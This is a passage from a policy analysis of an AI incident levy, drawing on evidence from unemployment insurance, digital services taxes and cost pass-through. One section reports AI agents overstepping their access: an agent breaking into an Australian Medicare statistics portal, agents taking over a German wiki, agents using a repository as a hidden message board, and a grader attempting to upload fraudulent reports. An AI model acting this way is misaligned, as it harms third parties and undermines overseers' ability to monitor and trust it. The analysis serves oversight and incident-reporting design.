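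Guo's results help separate the effects of timing and competition, because the state tax increases were only partly firm-specific. They raised taxes for many high-layoff employers in a state at once. Nearly a quarter of the employers in the sample were in construction, and a builder facing a higher tax would often have competed for workers with other builders facing it too.

If competition had been the only obstacle, pay at these employers should have fallen noticeably. It did not, which suggests that slow wage adjustment was also an obstacle. The test is imperfect because a construction worker could also leave for an employer in another industry with few layoffs and a low tax. Three years may also be too short for wages to adjust fully, particularly after a recession that had already left many employers wanting to cut pay but unable to.

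### Gaps in the evidence

Guo could not see employers' actual tax rates, so inferred them from layoffs. Guo identified layoffs by looking for people who left a job and then had no recorded earnings for at least one quarter. Some of those people had moved to another state, and others never claimed benefits and so did not raise their employer's rate. The sample must therefore include some employers whose rates were well below the maximum. Including them would make the effect on hiring look smaller than it was at firms that paid the maximum rate, and could hide a modest fall in wages.

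The data also cannot show whether employers replaced staff with contractors, who do not count for the tax. If they did, some of the jobs counted as lost continued as contract work.

The firms in both recent studies were also unusual because they had been laying people off, mostly in or around a deep recession. The Florida results for 2003 to 2007 suggest that the same tax has less effect in better times. Guo cites work by Biró and colleagues in which less productive firms responded to payroll tax changes by adjusting employment, while more productive ones passed tax cuts on to their workers. High-layoff employers are probably mostly less productive, so a successful firm might pass more of an experience-rated charge on to its staff.

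Johnston calculates that UI tax increases accounted for about 12% of US unemployment in 2010 and 2011. This assumes that when a firm did not hire someone because of the tax increases, no other firm hired that person, and Johnston notes that the total would be smaller if rival firms hired some of these people. The estimates for individual firms do not depend on this assumption, but they cannot show how much the tax reduced activity across the whole economy.

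Carloni (2021), in *Revisiting the Extent to Which Payroll Taxes Are Passed Through to Employees*, a Congressional Budget Office working paper, describes US evidence on who bears payroll taxes as limited and generally not applicable to federal payroll taxes, which are the same for all employers. The 2024 version of Guo's paper, published in the *Journal of Public Economics*, reaches the same main conclusion as the earlier versions: lower hiring and minimal pass-through to earnings.

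The largest gap in these studies is that none measured prices or profits, only pay and jobs. If workers' pay did not fall, the cost went to the owners, to customers, or to people the firm would otherwise have employed, and the data do not show how it was divided. The average Florida firm near the ceiling owed an extra $3,580 for each percentage point. If its yearly sales were $5 million, an invented but plausible figure, it could have recovered the whole amount by raising its prices by 0.07%. Competition from firms with lower rates would have made even that harder, but such a small increase would be difficult to detect in any price data. The fall in hiring does not show who bore the cost either, because a firm that raises its prices sells less and needs fewer workers.

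## Less harm, or less recorded harm

An employer that wants a lower unemployment insurance (UI) tax rate can lay off fewer people, or it can lay off just as many and try to stop them from drawing benefits. Either way its tax falls, but only the first saves jobs. An AI developer facing an incident levy would have a similar choice between preventing incidents and keeping them off its record.

### Do employers lay off fewer people?

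Employers can reduce benefit claims without reducing layoffs, so data on jobs are better evidence than data on claims. Duggan and colleagues used employment counts for 79 industries in 46 states from 2001 to 2019 to test whether employers cut fewer jobs in a downturn when layoffs would raise their tax more.

They measured the penalty as the extra tax per worker that an employer would owe the next year if it laid off 10% of its staff. They assumed that 32% of the people laid off would claim benefits, for 16 weeks at about $435 a week, which averages about $2,230 per layoff. In a state with a three-year benefit ratio, the penalty is then

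10% × $2,230 × slope / 3

If the slope of the tax schedule is 1.2, the penalty is $89 per worker, which is also the average in the data. An employer with 100 workers that laid off 10 of them would owe about $8,900 more in tax the next year, or $890 per layoff. The full cost is higher because the tax usually stays higher for several years.

To find downturns that a state's own policies had not caused, Duggan and colleagues looked at employment in the same industry in the rest of the country. When employment fell by 10% elsewhere, it normally fell by about 9% in the state. The average penalty, which was fairly small, made that fall about 11% smaller, so an employer with 100 workers would cut roughly eight jobs instead of nine.

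The penalty had no visible effect on growth in good years. There is evidence that higher unemployment insurance taxes reduce hiring, but it concerns firms already paying for past layoffs, so the two findings do not conflict.

States did not set their penalties at random, so other differences between states could explain part of the result. The estimate changed little when Duggan and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between industries in each state and for yearly changes in each state's economy. Their figure of 852,000 jobs saved in 2008 is much rougher, because it applies the average effect to all 146 million jobs in the country.

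Earlier studies found larger effects, mostly on temporary layoffs, in which a firm sends workers home and later recalls them. If the firm pays only part of the cost of their unemployment benefits, other employers subsidize the layoff. According to Duggan and colleagues, Topel estimated in 1983 that this subsidy raised unemployment from temporary layoffs by 30%. Card and Levine found in 1994 that stronger experience rating was associated with fewer temporary layoffs, especially in recessions, and with smaller seasonal swings.

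These results may not carry over to the present. Johnston cites estimates that employers in the 1970s and early 1980s paid only 40% to 50% of the benefits they caused, while Florida firms now pay 87% within two years. Temporary layoffs also matter less, since in Johnston's data former employers recalled only 6% of the workers who claimed benefits.

### The firms that did not respond

The industries that lay people off most cut jobs in a downturn regardless of the penalty. Duggan and colleagues found this by looking separately at the quarter of industries with the highest tax rates, which includes construction and temporary staffing. In the remaining industries, the penalty's effect was more than 50% larger than the estimate for all industries across good and bad years.

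Johnston found something similar among Florida firms close to the maximum tax rate, where the penalty for another layoff shrinks to nothing. Over time, the same firm tended to lay off more people when its penalty was larger, even though firms with larger penalties laid off fewer people than firms with smaller ones. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a response as large as a standard model of hiring predicts.

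As with hiring, Johnston's explanation is that these firms are short of cash. A firm that can't make next month's payroll will lay people off even if that raises its tax next year. Seasonal work may explain more of the pattern in construction, where a firm with no winter projects has little for its workers to do.

For AI, this suggests that a levy would most change the behavior of developers with enough money to plan ahead. A startup that needs to release an agent before its money runs out might accept the risk of a higher rate later. The comparison is weaker for the largest developers, which may have both many incidents and plenty of cash.

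### Contested claims

Washington State's switch from a uniform tax rate to experience rating in 1985 shows both ways of improving a record. Claims relative to employment fell by 10% to 18% compared with the trend in other states, depending on how the comparison allows for the business cycle. The seasonal swing in claims narrowed by 16% to 31%. These figures are imprecise because only one state made the change. A comparison with just Oregon and Idaho, using yearly changes in all three states' marginal charges, shows a fall in claims of about 8%.

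Over the same period, the rate at which the state denied claims because the worker had quit or been fired for misconduct rose by 51% to 66%. Before 1985, a Washington employer gained nothing by disputing a former worker's account of why the job ended. Under experience rating, winning the dispute kept the benefits off the employer's record.

Denials for other reasons, such as not looking for work, fell by 9% to 17%. Employers have little to do with those decisions, so the state had probably not become stricter in general. But the comparison with Oregon and Idaho gives a fall of 45%, which is hard to attribute to experience rating and suggests that something else was changing too.

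A rough calculation shows how much each response contributed. Before the change, Washington received about 42,000 claims a month and denied about 5% of them because of how the job had ended. Suppose claims fell by 14% and the denial rate rose by 58%, both near the middle of their ranges.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed per month | 42,000 | 36,100 |
| Denied over how the job ended | 2,100 | 2,900 |
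| Remaining claims | 39,900 | 33,300 |

If the denial rate had stayed at 5%, about 34,300 claims would have remained. The extra denials therefore account for about 1,000 of the 6,600 fewer claims charged to employers, or roughly one sixth. The share could be larger if some people stopped filing because they expected their employer to object. Duggan and colleagues cite later research in Washington by Lachowska, Sorkin and Woodbury, who found that workers at firms that appealed more often were less likely to file claims.

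If a worker really had quit, the denial was correct and the dispute made the employer's record more accurate. Otherwise, the state wrongly refused the worker benefits and the employer's record looked better than it should have. The totals do not show how many of the extra denials were of each kind.

Alder could similarly argue that the clinic chain was at fault for not keeping backups. That might be true, but Alder would have the agent's logs and engineers to explain them, while the clinics might have only a damaged database.

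### Injuries, disability and new companies

The same problem affects other experience-rated insurance. Many US employers pay more for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers workplace injuries, after their employees make claims. In the Netherlands and Finland, larger employers pay more toward disability benefits when more of their staff start receiving them. An employer can lower these charges by making work safer, or by persuading an injured worker to take sick leave instead of filing a claim. A drop in claims is therefore weak evidence of safer work unless a source outside the employer's control, such as hospital admissions, shows the same drop.

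Employers can also improve their records by choosing whom they hire. Duggan and colleagues mention the concern that firms may avoid workers who are likely to be laid off or who would take a long time to find another job, which would leave those workers worse off.

A firm can also escape a bad record by moving its workers to a new company. Suppose a Florida employer pays the maximum unemployment tax rate of 5.4% on the first $7,000 of wages for each of its 100 workers. It owes $37,800 a year. If it could transfer them all and pay the 2.7% rate for new firms, it would owe $18,900 without having prevented any layoffs. Employers did this often enough that it became known as "SUTA dumping", after the state unemployment tax acts.

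The federal SUTA Dumping Prevention Act of 2004 requires states to transfer an employer's record when its business moves to another company under the same ownership, management or control. It also requires states to penalize people who knowingly break these rules. Florida, for example, imposes a surcharge of two percentage points for such violations.

A similar rule for AI would be harder to enforce. A state can see that the same 100 people now appear on another company's payroll, but to prove that a new company's model came from Alder's old one, an authority might need the model's weights or training records, which the two companies would control.

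### When only the developer knows

Someone who loses a job has good reason to file an unemployment insurance claim, but the victim of an AI incident may not know that anything happened. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's national health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timing from emails and texts released to Australia's parliament.

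| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

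In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the breach happened on July 18, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Whichever date is correct, OpenAI knew of the breach for about four weeks before it told Australia. Australian agencies had not detected it themselves, and Albanese said an inquiry would examine why.

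OpenAI was also the main source on how serious the breach was. In its email, the company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted data. According to ABC News, the government was not confident that it understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials nearly two weeks later. Ministers said no personal information was involved and that the data had since become public.

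An incident levy that counted only damage to victims might therefore charge almost nothing for this breach. If it also counted the cost of the response (closing the portal, moving the data and running the inquiry), the charge would depend partly on how thoroughly the victim investigated.

OpenAI found the breach through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 cases on the company's disclosure page by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. Several occurred in training or testing, so a levy limited to products on sale would not cover them.

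The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a case. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity" by September 26. A single published case can involve several organizations, and some notifications may have concerned minor activity. Charging per case would still give a very different result from charging per affected organization.

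### Incidents that outsiders found first

In one case, outsiders published the evidence before OpenAI did. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then acknowledged not disclosing the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks.

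The researchers could do this because the agents had left their messages on a public site. In another case, agents used an internal OpenAI software repository as a message board. The public learned of that case from OpenAI, which disclosed it as one of six under a new voluntary framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). OpenAI called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

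Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). More complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer, and a levy would be most likely to charge for these. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leaders, but a levy would give those leaders a financial reason to reject their appeals.

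Forlini reports that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all traffic from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations. If a levy were based on a simple count of incidents, better monitoring could raise a developer's bill. Suppose developers Alder and Birch each have 40 incidents a year. Alder monitors all its traffic and finds all 40, while Birch monitors a quarter of its traffic and finds 10, so Alder would look four times as dangerous.

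The authority could divide each count by the share of traffic monitored, which gives 40 for both. This works only if the monitored quarter is typical of the rest. Birch could concentrate its monitoring on harmless tasks, so the authority would have to choose the sample itself or have an auditor choose it.

The monitors also make mistakes. In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Forlini reports that the automated grader did not consistently flag this. In another case, on October 6, the grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports on an evaluation. An authority that relied on the developer's automated records would inherit these errors.

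Hiding incidents from an authority could also make it harder for a developer to learn from them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. If a written investigation could raise the levy, managers might prefer a quick fix without a report, and other teams would then not hear about the failure.

### What developers must report

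The EU has the most specific reporting deadlines. Developers that signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web. The deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. Reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities but not to the public, so outsiders cannot check whether any are missing.

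If the Australian portal had belonged to an EU government and the breach had counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 17 at the latest. It sent its email 24 days after that. But the 54 days before August 12 would not have counted toward the deadline if nobody at the company knew about the breach. A deadline that starts when a developer learns of a breach encourages quick reporting but gives the developer no reason to look for breaches.

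The wiki posts show another gap. The Next Web points out that misbehavior with no security breach and no measurable harm fits neither category.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53 of 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's limit will be 72 hours from January 2027. Both states' definitions of a reportable incident focus on catastrophes and physical injury, so neither would have clearly covered the portal breach. California's definition also covers cases where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

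These limits are reasonable for a law meant to alert the state to disasters, but they would leave a levy with little to charge for.

Companies have exploited gaps in other reporting laws. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine US industries. It describes how carmakers, when the rules on which safety documents to hand over were unclear, denied that defects existed or affected safety. One carmaker later recalled vehicles for the same problems regulators had identified.

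They also cite Kesari's study of data breaches. Some state laws did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. When states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. Consumers made these complaints, so companies could not have caused the drop simply by reporting less. The results suggest that a reporting duty can reduce harm without a levy, possibly because companies take more care when they know they will have to report.

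### Making it cheaper to report than to hide

A developer that considers only the levy will report an incident if reporting costs less than the charge it can expect from staying silent. If q is the chance that someone else reveals the incident, the condition is

charge if reported ≤ q × charge if someone else reveals it

Reporting the clinic incident would cost Alder $90 million in extra levy. If there is a 30% chance that the incident comes out anyway and the charge is the same either way, staying silent costs Alder $27 million on average, which saves it $63 million. To remove that advantage, the charge for a hidden incident that comes out has to be at least $90 million / 0.3, or $300 million.

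Such a penalty has to be exempt from any cap on the levy rate. It also works poorly on firms that could not pay it. A startup with $50 million in assets and the same 30% chance of discovery expects to lose at most $15 million by staying silent, so it would hide any incident that cost more than that to report. Large penalties also give developers a stronger reason to destroy evidence. If Alder could cut the chance of discovery to 10% by deleting its logs, the charge for a hidden incident would have to rise to $900 million. The penalty would therefore have to come with a duty to keep logs.

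#### Credit for self-reporting

The authority could instead halve the charge for developers that report their own incidents. Alder would then pay $45 million for a reported incident, and the charge for a hidden one would need to be only $150 million. But Alder would also save only $45 million by preventing the incident, so it would have less reason to be careful. The authority could restore that incentive by doubling the standard charge to $180 million and keeping the discount, but Alder would then pay $90 million for a reported incident again, and the charge for a hidden one would again have to be $300 million.

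A discount therefore still requires a large gap between the two charges. It may be easier to defend politically than a penalty, and managers may respond to it differently, but a developer that considers only its costs would treat a discount and a penalty the same.

#### Penalties for late reports

A surcharge for each day of delay would encourage developers to report incidents soon after discovering them. It should probably include a fixed amount per day, since a percentage of the harm would be almost nothing for an incident like the portal breach.

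It is difficult to choose when the delay should start. If it starts on the day of the incident, a developer that searches its old records and finds something from months ago owes a large surcharge. It might therefore choose not to search, or not to tell anyone what it found. If the delay starts on the day of discovery, the developer can avoid the surcharge by never searching.

One compromise is to measure the delay for a self-reported incident from the date the developer discovered it, but charge the full $300 million for any incident that an outsider reveals first, even if the developer did not know about it. Alder would then have a reason to look for incidents before someone else found them. The rule would sometimes be harsh on a developer that searched carefully and missed something. It would also require evidence of when employees first knew about an incident, which would have to come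 from the company's own messages and staff.

#### Reports from outside

More outside reporters would raise the chance of discovery, so the authority could use smaller penalties. If the chance in the clinic example rose from 30% to 60%, the charge for hiding the incident could fall from $300 million to $150 million.

Several groups could report AI incidents. In a study of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft that Wei and Heim describe, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the federal database and added information to another 7%. The pesticide reporting system collects information from farm workers, doctors, poison control centers and others. Ordinary users may need an easier way to report. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem went to the retailer or service provider, and only 10% went to a government agency.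 For AI, an authority could require companies that sell access to a model to forward the complaints they receive.

Deployers might have reasons to stay silent. If Alder's contract made the clinic chain reimburse it for any rise in the levy, reporting an incident could cost the chain money. The law would have to ban such clauses for the chain to be a useful source of reports. Employees may fear retaliation, and Wei and Heim note that anonymous reporting reduces the risk but makes it harder to follow up. Competitors are well placed to spot some incidents, but Birch would have a reason to exaggerate because it gains when Alder pays more. The authority would spend time checking weak or false reports, and developers would spend time answering them.

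### Charging for near misses

Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are far more common than serious harm. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

Near misses are attractive for setting a rate because they happen more often than catastrophes. For a once-a-century catastrophe, the credibility formula gives a three-year record a weight of only 3%. If near misses were 300 times as common and varied between developers to the same degree, their record over the same period would get a weight of 90%. But the estimate would be useful only if near misses predicted catastrophes. Many small failures to follow formatting instructions, for example, might reveal nothing about the risk of a serious cyberattack.

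Charging for near misses would give developers a strong reason to hide them. Suppose one in 300 near misses becomes a $90 million incident, so the authority charges $300,000 for each near miss. Because nobody outside the company has been harmed, the chance that someone else reveals a particular near miss might be 1%. The charge for hiding it would then have to be $30 million for the expected charge to equal $300,000. A developer could also avoid the $300,000 by turning off the monitor that would have detected the near miss.

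Wei and Heim report a consensus that organizations should be able to report their own near misses without punishment. In aviation, pilots and other staff send reports to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use them for enforcement. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. Only 23 of about 800 companies joined a similar system for railroads, so protection from punishment is not always enough to get companies to take part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as willing as airlines to share information, because they compete intensely and guard technical details.

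An authority could charge nothing for near misses that developers report themselves and charge only for those they hide. Reporting would then cost less than hiding, however small the chance of discovery. But the authority could not use the reports to raise a developer's rate, which was the reason for collecting them. It could still use them to decide which systems to test, as long as filing more reports did not raise a developer's charge.

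Free reporting might also lead developers to send so many trivial reports that the authority missed the serious ones. It would give them a reason to describe harmful incidents as near misses, and the authority would need evidence from the people affected to tell the difference.

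## What other sellers did when they were charged

The unemployment insurance studies measured pay and jobs, but an incident levy would reach customers through prices. Large technology companies already face a similar charge. Since 2019, several European countries have introduced digital services taxes, which take a percentage of the revenue that big online platforms earn from local users. Ramzanali includes such a tax among the ways to tax AI companies. Every company that owes the tax pays the same rate, so these taxes mainly show what happens when large rivals face a common charge. The best evidence on cost changes at a single firm comes from oil refining, office supplies and Belgian manufacturing.

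### Surcharges on ads, apps and seller fees

Only very large companies owe these taxes. France, Italy and Spain apply them only to companies with worldwide revenue above €750 million and a minimum amount of local revenue, according to *Navigating the Amazon* (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2025). An audit cited in the paper found that five companies paid about 90% of the UK tax.

Google adds a surcharge for digital taxes as a separate line on advertisers' invoices, at rates listed in its *Jurisdiction-specific surcharges*. Meta absorbed the taxes for years. In March 2026 it told advertisers that it would start charging them for the taxes on July 1, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Hikes Fees for Advertisers to Cover Europe’s Digital Taxes* (2026). Reuters reported Meta's rates.

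| Country | Tax rate | Google's ad surcharge | Meta's ad fee from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2% | 2% since November 2020 | 2% |
| Austria | 5% | 5% since November 2020 | 5% |
| France | 3% | 2% since May 2021 | 3% |
| Spain | 3% | 2%, then 3% since July 2024 | 3% |
| Italy | 3% | 2%, then 2.5% since July 2024 | 3% |

Tax Notes (2021) pointed out that Google's British and Austrian surcharges matched the tax while its French one fell a point short.

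Google also removes surcharges quickly. It introduced a 2.5% fee in Canada in October 2024 and dropped it nine months later. *Country-specific fees in Display & Video 360*, which covers one of Google's ad-buying tools, shows the Turkish surcharge falling from 4.5% to 2.25% on January 1, 2027. A developer could add and drop a levy surcharge in the same way.

A seller can add a surcharge for a tax and still bear most of the tax itself. Suppose an advertiser in Austria has €100 a month to spend, including fees. With the 5% surcharge, it buys €95.24 of ads and pays €4.76 on top. Google collects the same €100 as before and still owes about €5 in tax. Google sells much of its advertising by auction, so if most advertisers cut their bids to stay within budget, Google would bear most of the tax. The difference between Google and Meta before 2026 may therefore have been smaller than it appears from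 their invoices.

Apple shared the cost with app developers. SiliconANGLE (2020) reported that it would deduct 2% from an app's UK earnings, and 3% in France and Italy, before taking its commission. With a 30% commission, a developer used to keep £70 of every £100 in UK sales. After the £2 deduction, Apple takes 30% of £98, so the developer keeps £68.60. The developer loses £1.40, and Apple's commission falls by 60 pence. Together these cover Apple's tax bill if it owes tax on the full £100. If it owes tax only on its commission, the bill is about 60 pence, and the £2 deduction more than covers it. In Turkey, Apple raised App Store prices by 7.5%, according to PYMNTS.

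Amazon raised its fees for UK sellers by 2% in September 2020. It responded to France's digital services tax by saying it "had no choice but to pass it down to selling partners", Tax Notes reported. Amazon also predicted that many of those sellers would raise their own prices. An economic assessment cited by the Tax Foundation had forecast that consumers would bear 55% of the French tax, online sellers 40% and digital companies 5%.

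### Who paid the tax on Amazon

Langenmayr and Muddasani tested such predictions with data on shop prices and on Amazon's fees for storing, packing and delivering sellers' goods. The fee data came from 14 price lists that Amazon published between December 2017 and February 2022. The researchers compared countries that had introduced a tax with countries that had not yet done so and with Germany, which never did.

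The consumer price figures come from comparing identical products sold on Amazon by independent sellers that use its warehouses and by Amazon itself. Amazon owes the tax on the fees it charges those sellers, but not on its own sales. The table shows how much the independent sellers' prices rose relative to Amazon's in the year after the tax began.

| Country | Tax rate | Change in Amazon's fees (standard error) | Relative change in sellers' prices | Price increase per €1 or £1 of tax (95% range) |
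|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2% | +6.8% (2.2) | +1.7% | 1.32–2.73 |
| France | 3% | +2.5% (1.1) | +2.2% | 1.08–2.27 |
| Spain | 3% | +2.4% (0.8) | +2.6% | 1.71–2.71 |
| Italy | 3% | +1.6% (1.5) | +0.8% | 0.16–1.07 |

The figures in the last column are larger than the percentages might suggest because Amazon owes the tax on its fees, which are only part of the price. For a typical French product, the tax came to about 23 cents, while the price before value-added tax rose by 25 to 53 cents.

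The 2025 draft's main estimate was that Amazon raised its fees by about half the tax on average, though other methods in the draft gave higher figures. In the later version, Langenmayr and Muddasani (2026) report that Amazon raised its fees by roughly the full amount of the tax in most countries.

The tax can't explain all of the UK fee increase, which was larger than the 2% rise Amazon had announced. Germany was the only country in the comparison that never had a tax, so any other increase in Amazon's UK costs could look like an effect of the tax. The UK started collecting the tax in April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting retail.

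There are similar doubts about consumers paying up to £2.73 for each pound of tax. Langenmayr and Muddasani suggest that sellers may have rounded prices up to figures such as 9.99, or that Amazon may have raised other fees. In France, something other than the tax must have affected the gap between independent sellers' prices and Amazon's. French law limits discounts on new books, so the tax should have had little effect on their prices, yet independent sellers' book prices fell by almost 4% relative to Amazon's. There is reasonably good evidence of full pass-through in France, Spain and the UK, but only weak evidence of much more than that.

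Italy was the exception. Amazon had less than 18% of the market there, compared with 22% in Spain and 36% in Germany. Langenmayr and Muddasani think Amazon may have absorbed part of the tax in Italy to attract sellers. The number of sellers rose significantly after the tax only in Italy.

These results do not show what would happen to a service that costs almost nothing to supply. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* raises the possibility that digital companies, rather than consumers, bear these taxes because some of their revenue costs little extra to earn. That fits the theory of revenue levies, but Amazon's warehouse fees are a poor test of it because storing and delivering parcels is expensive. The taxes also applied to the main platforms together, unlike Alder's extra levy.

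### One refinery's costs and everyone's costs

In *Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks*, Muehlegger and Sweeney (2017) used the US fracking boom to separate costs specific to one firm from costs that firms share. From about 2010, new drilling methods made crude oil cheaper for some refineries than for others. Much of the new oil came from areas with few pipelines, such as North Dakota, and federal law prohibited most exports. The new oil was also light, and refineries built for heavy crude could not easily use it. Companies selling the same fuel in the same state therefore had very different costs.

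The data, from 2004 to 2015, include what each refining company paid for crude every month and its average wholesale price in each state. Crude makes up over 90% of a refinery's variable costs. Muehlegger and Sweeney estimated how a company's price responded to its own crude costs, its direct rivals' costs, other US refiners' costs and the world oil price. Adding these responses one at a time, in that order, gives the effect of a charge on a wider and wider group. Muehlegger and Sweeney then applied the results to a hypothetical carbon tax that would cost refineries an average of $1.43 a barrel.

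| Who pays the tax | Price increase per barrel | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| One refinery | $0.08 | 6% |
| The refinery and its regional rivals | $0.38 | 26% |
| All US refineries | $0.46 | 32% |
| All US refineries and importers | $1.37 | 96% |

The one-firm figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the true value could be anywhere from zero to about 11%. An alternative method, meant to correct for errors in the cost data, gave 1%.

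A tax on all US refineries would raise fuel prices by only an estimated third of its amount, because foreign refineries could still sell fuel in the United States without paying it. An incident levy would likewise not apply to developers outside its reach.

The 96% figure is less certain than it looks because it depends heavily on the world oil price. That price rises with demand for fuel as well as with refiners' costs, and stronger demand raises fuel prices independently of those costs. But Muehlegger and Sweeney cite other research that also found almost full pass-through for renewable fuel credits, a cost that applies to every gallon of road fuel sold in the United States.

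The carbon tax, like an incident levy, would differ between rivals. The cleanest tenth of refineries would owe less than $1 a barrel and the dirtiest tenth more than $2. Muehlegger and Sweeney predict that, if imports were taxed too, 45% of refiners would raise prices by more than their own tax because their closest competitors would owe more. The other 55% would absorb part of their tax. These results are simulated from responses to crude oil costs, since no such tax existed, but they match the prediction that Birch could profit from Alder's higher rate.

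### Staples and the Belgian manufacturers

Office superstores also sell nearly identical goods. When Staples tried to merge with Office Depot in 1997, the companies argued that they would pass two-thirds of any cost savings on to customers as lower prices. In *Identifying the Firm-Specific Cost Pass-Through Rate* (1998), Ashenfelter, Ashmore and colleagues tested this claim for the Federal Trade Commission, which was trying to block the merger.

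Economists compared Staples' prices with its own costs and with Office Depot's costs. When both chains' costs rise, the cause is probably something they share, such as more expensive plastic for pens, so the comparison let the economists isolate the effect of costs that only Staples faced. A 1% fall in those costs lowered Staples' prices by 0.15%, a response of 15%. Both sides had an interest in the estimate, since a low figure helped the commission and a high one helped the companies. The judge relied on the 15% estimate and rejected the companies' figure.

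Firms with more distinctive products seem to pass on more of a cost increase. In *International Shocks, Variable Markups and Domestic Prices*, Amiti, Itskhoki and Konings (2018) studied manufacturers in many Belgian industries. Firms in the same industry bought materials from different countries and suppliers, so a change in import prices could raise one firm's costs without changing a competitor's.

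When a typical firm's own costs rose by 10% and its competitors' prices stayed the same, it raised its price by about 6%. When competitors raised their prices by 10% and its own costs stayed the same, it raised its price by about 4%. If every firm's costs rise by 10%, the two responses reinforce each other until all prices are 10% higher:

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 10% = 10%

The average combines very different responses from large and small firms. Firms with at least 100 workers, which usually had at least 2% of their market, raised prices by slightly less than 5% after a 10% increase in their own costs. Small firms raised theirs by the full 10% and gave little weight to competitors' prices.

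The theory that a small seller cannot pass on a charge that its rivals escape assumes that they all sell identical products. The small Belgian firms behaved more like sellers of specialized products, who add a fixed percentage to their costs, so their pricing does not necessarily contradict the theory. They could still have lost customers by passing on the charge.

These percentages compare the percentage rise in price with the percentage rise in cost, so the share passed on in dollars can be different. Suppose a large Belgian firm spends $100 to make a product and sells it for $125. If its cost rises by 10% ($10) and its price by 5% ($6.25), it passes on 62.5% of the added cost in dollars.

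But the percentages apply almost directly to a levy on revenue, because Alder's extra 1.5% acts like a 1.5% rise in its cost of supply. If Alder responded like a large Belgian manufacturer, it would raise its price by about 0.75% and recover roughly half of the levy on each sale. If it responded like Staples, it would raise its price by a little over 0.2% and recover about 15%.

Competitors' responses can take time. *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-through into Consumer Prices* (Amiti, Heise and Weinstein, 2026) attributes 36% of the effect of US tariffs on consumer prices to indirect causes, one of which is that American producers raised their markups once imports became more expensive. The direct effect appeared almost immediately, while the indirect effect took nine to twelve months. Birch might therefore raise its price well after Alder does, and a levy that changed every year could change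 again before Birch had fully responded.

### Charges that some competitors escape

Chicago taxed ride-sharing companies but not the taxis they competed with, much as Alder would pay more than Birch under an incident levy. In January 2020, the city replaced a flat fee of $0.72 per ride-sharing trip with charges of up to $3. The highest charge was for single rides that started or ended downtown.

*The Effects of Targeted Platform Taxes* (Leccese, 2025) compared changes in prices and trips when the tax began with changes at the same time a year earlier, to allow for the usual recovery after the holidays. Companies such as Uber and Lyft raised prices by more than the tax, making downtown trips over 12% more expensive. Some downtown riders switched from single rides to cheaper shared ones. Outside downtown, people took fewer rides of both kinds. The number of taxi trips did not change in either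 area.

Taxi companies gained no business even though the tax removed their price disadvantage on some trips. Before the tax, a three-mile downtown ride cost about $12.90 with a ride-sharing company and $14.82 in a taxi. With the extra $2.28 in tax, the ride-sharing trip would have cost $15.18. Riders who stayed with Uber or Lyft may have preferred booking through an app or thought taxis were hard to find. The comparison shows only short-run choices, because the pandemic disrupted travel about two months later.

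Leccese also describes how drivers' decisions can push a ride-hailing platform's pass-through above 100%. When fewer people request rides, drivers earn less and some stop working, which raises the price again. An AI developer has no direct equivalent of these drivers, so the Chicago figure probably overstates how much of a charge it could pass on, even if its customers were just as loyal.

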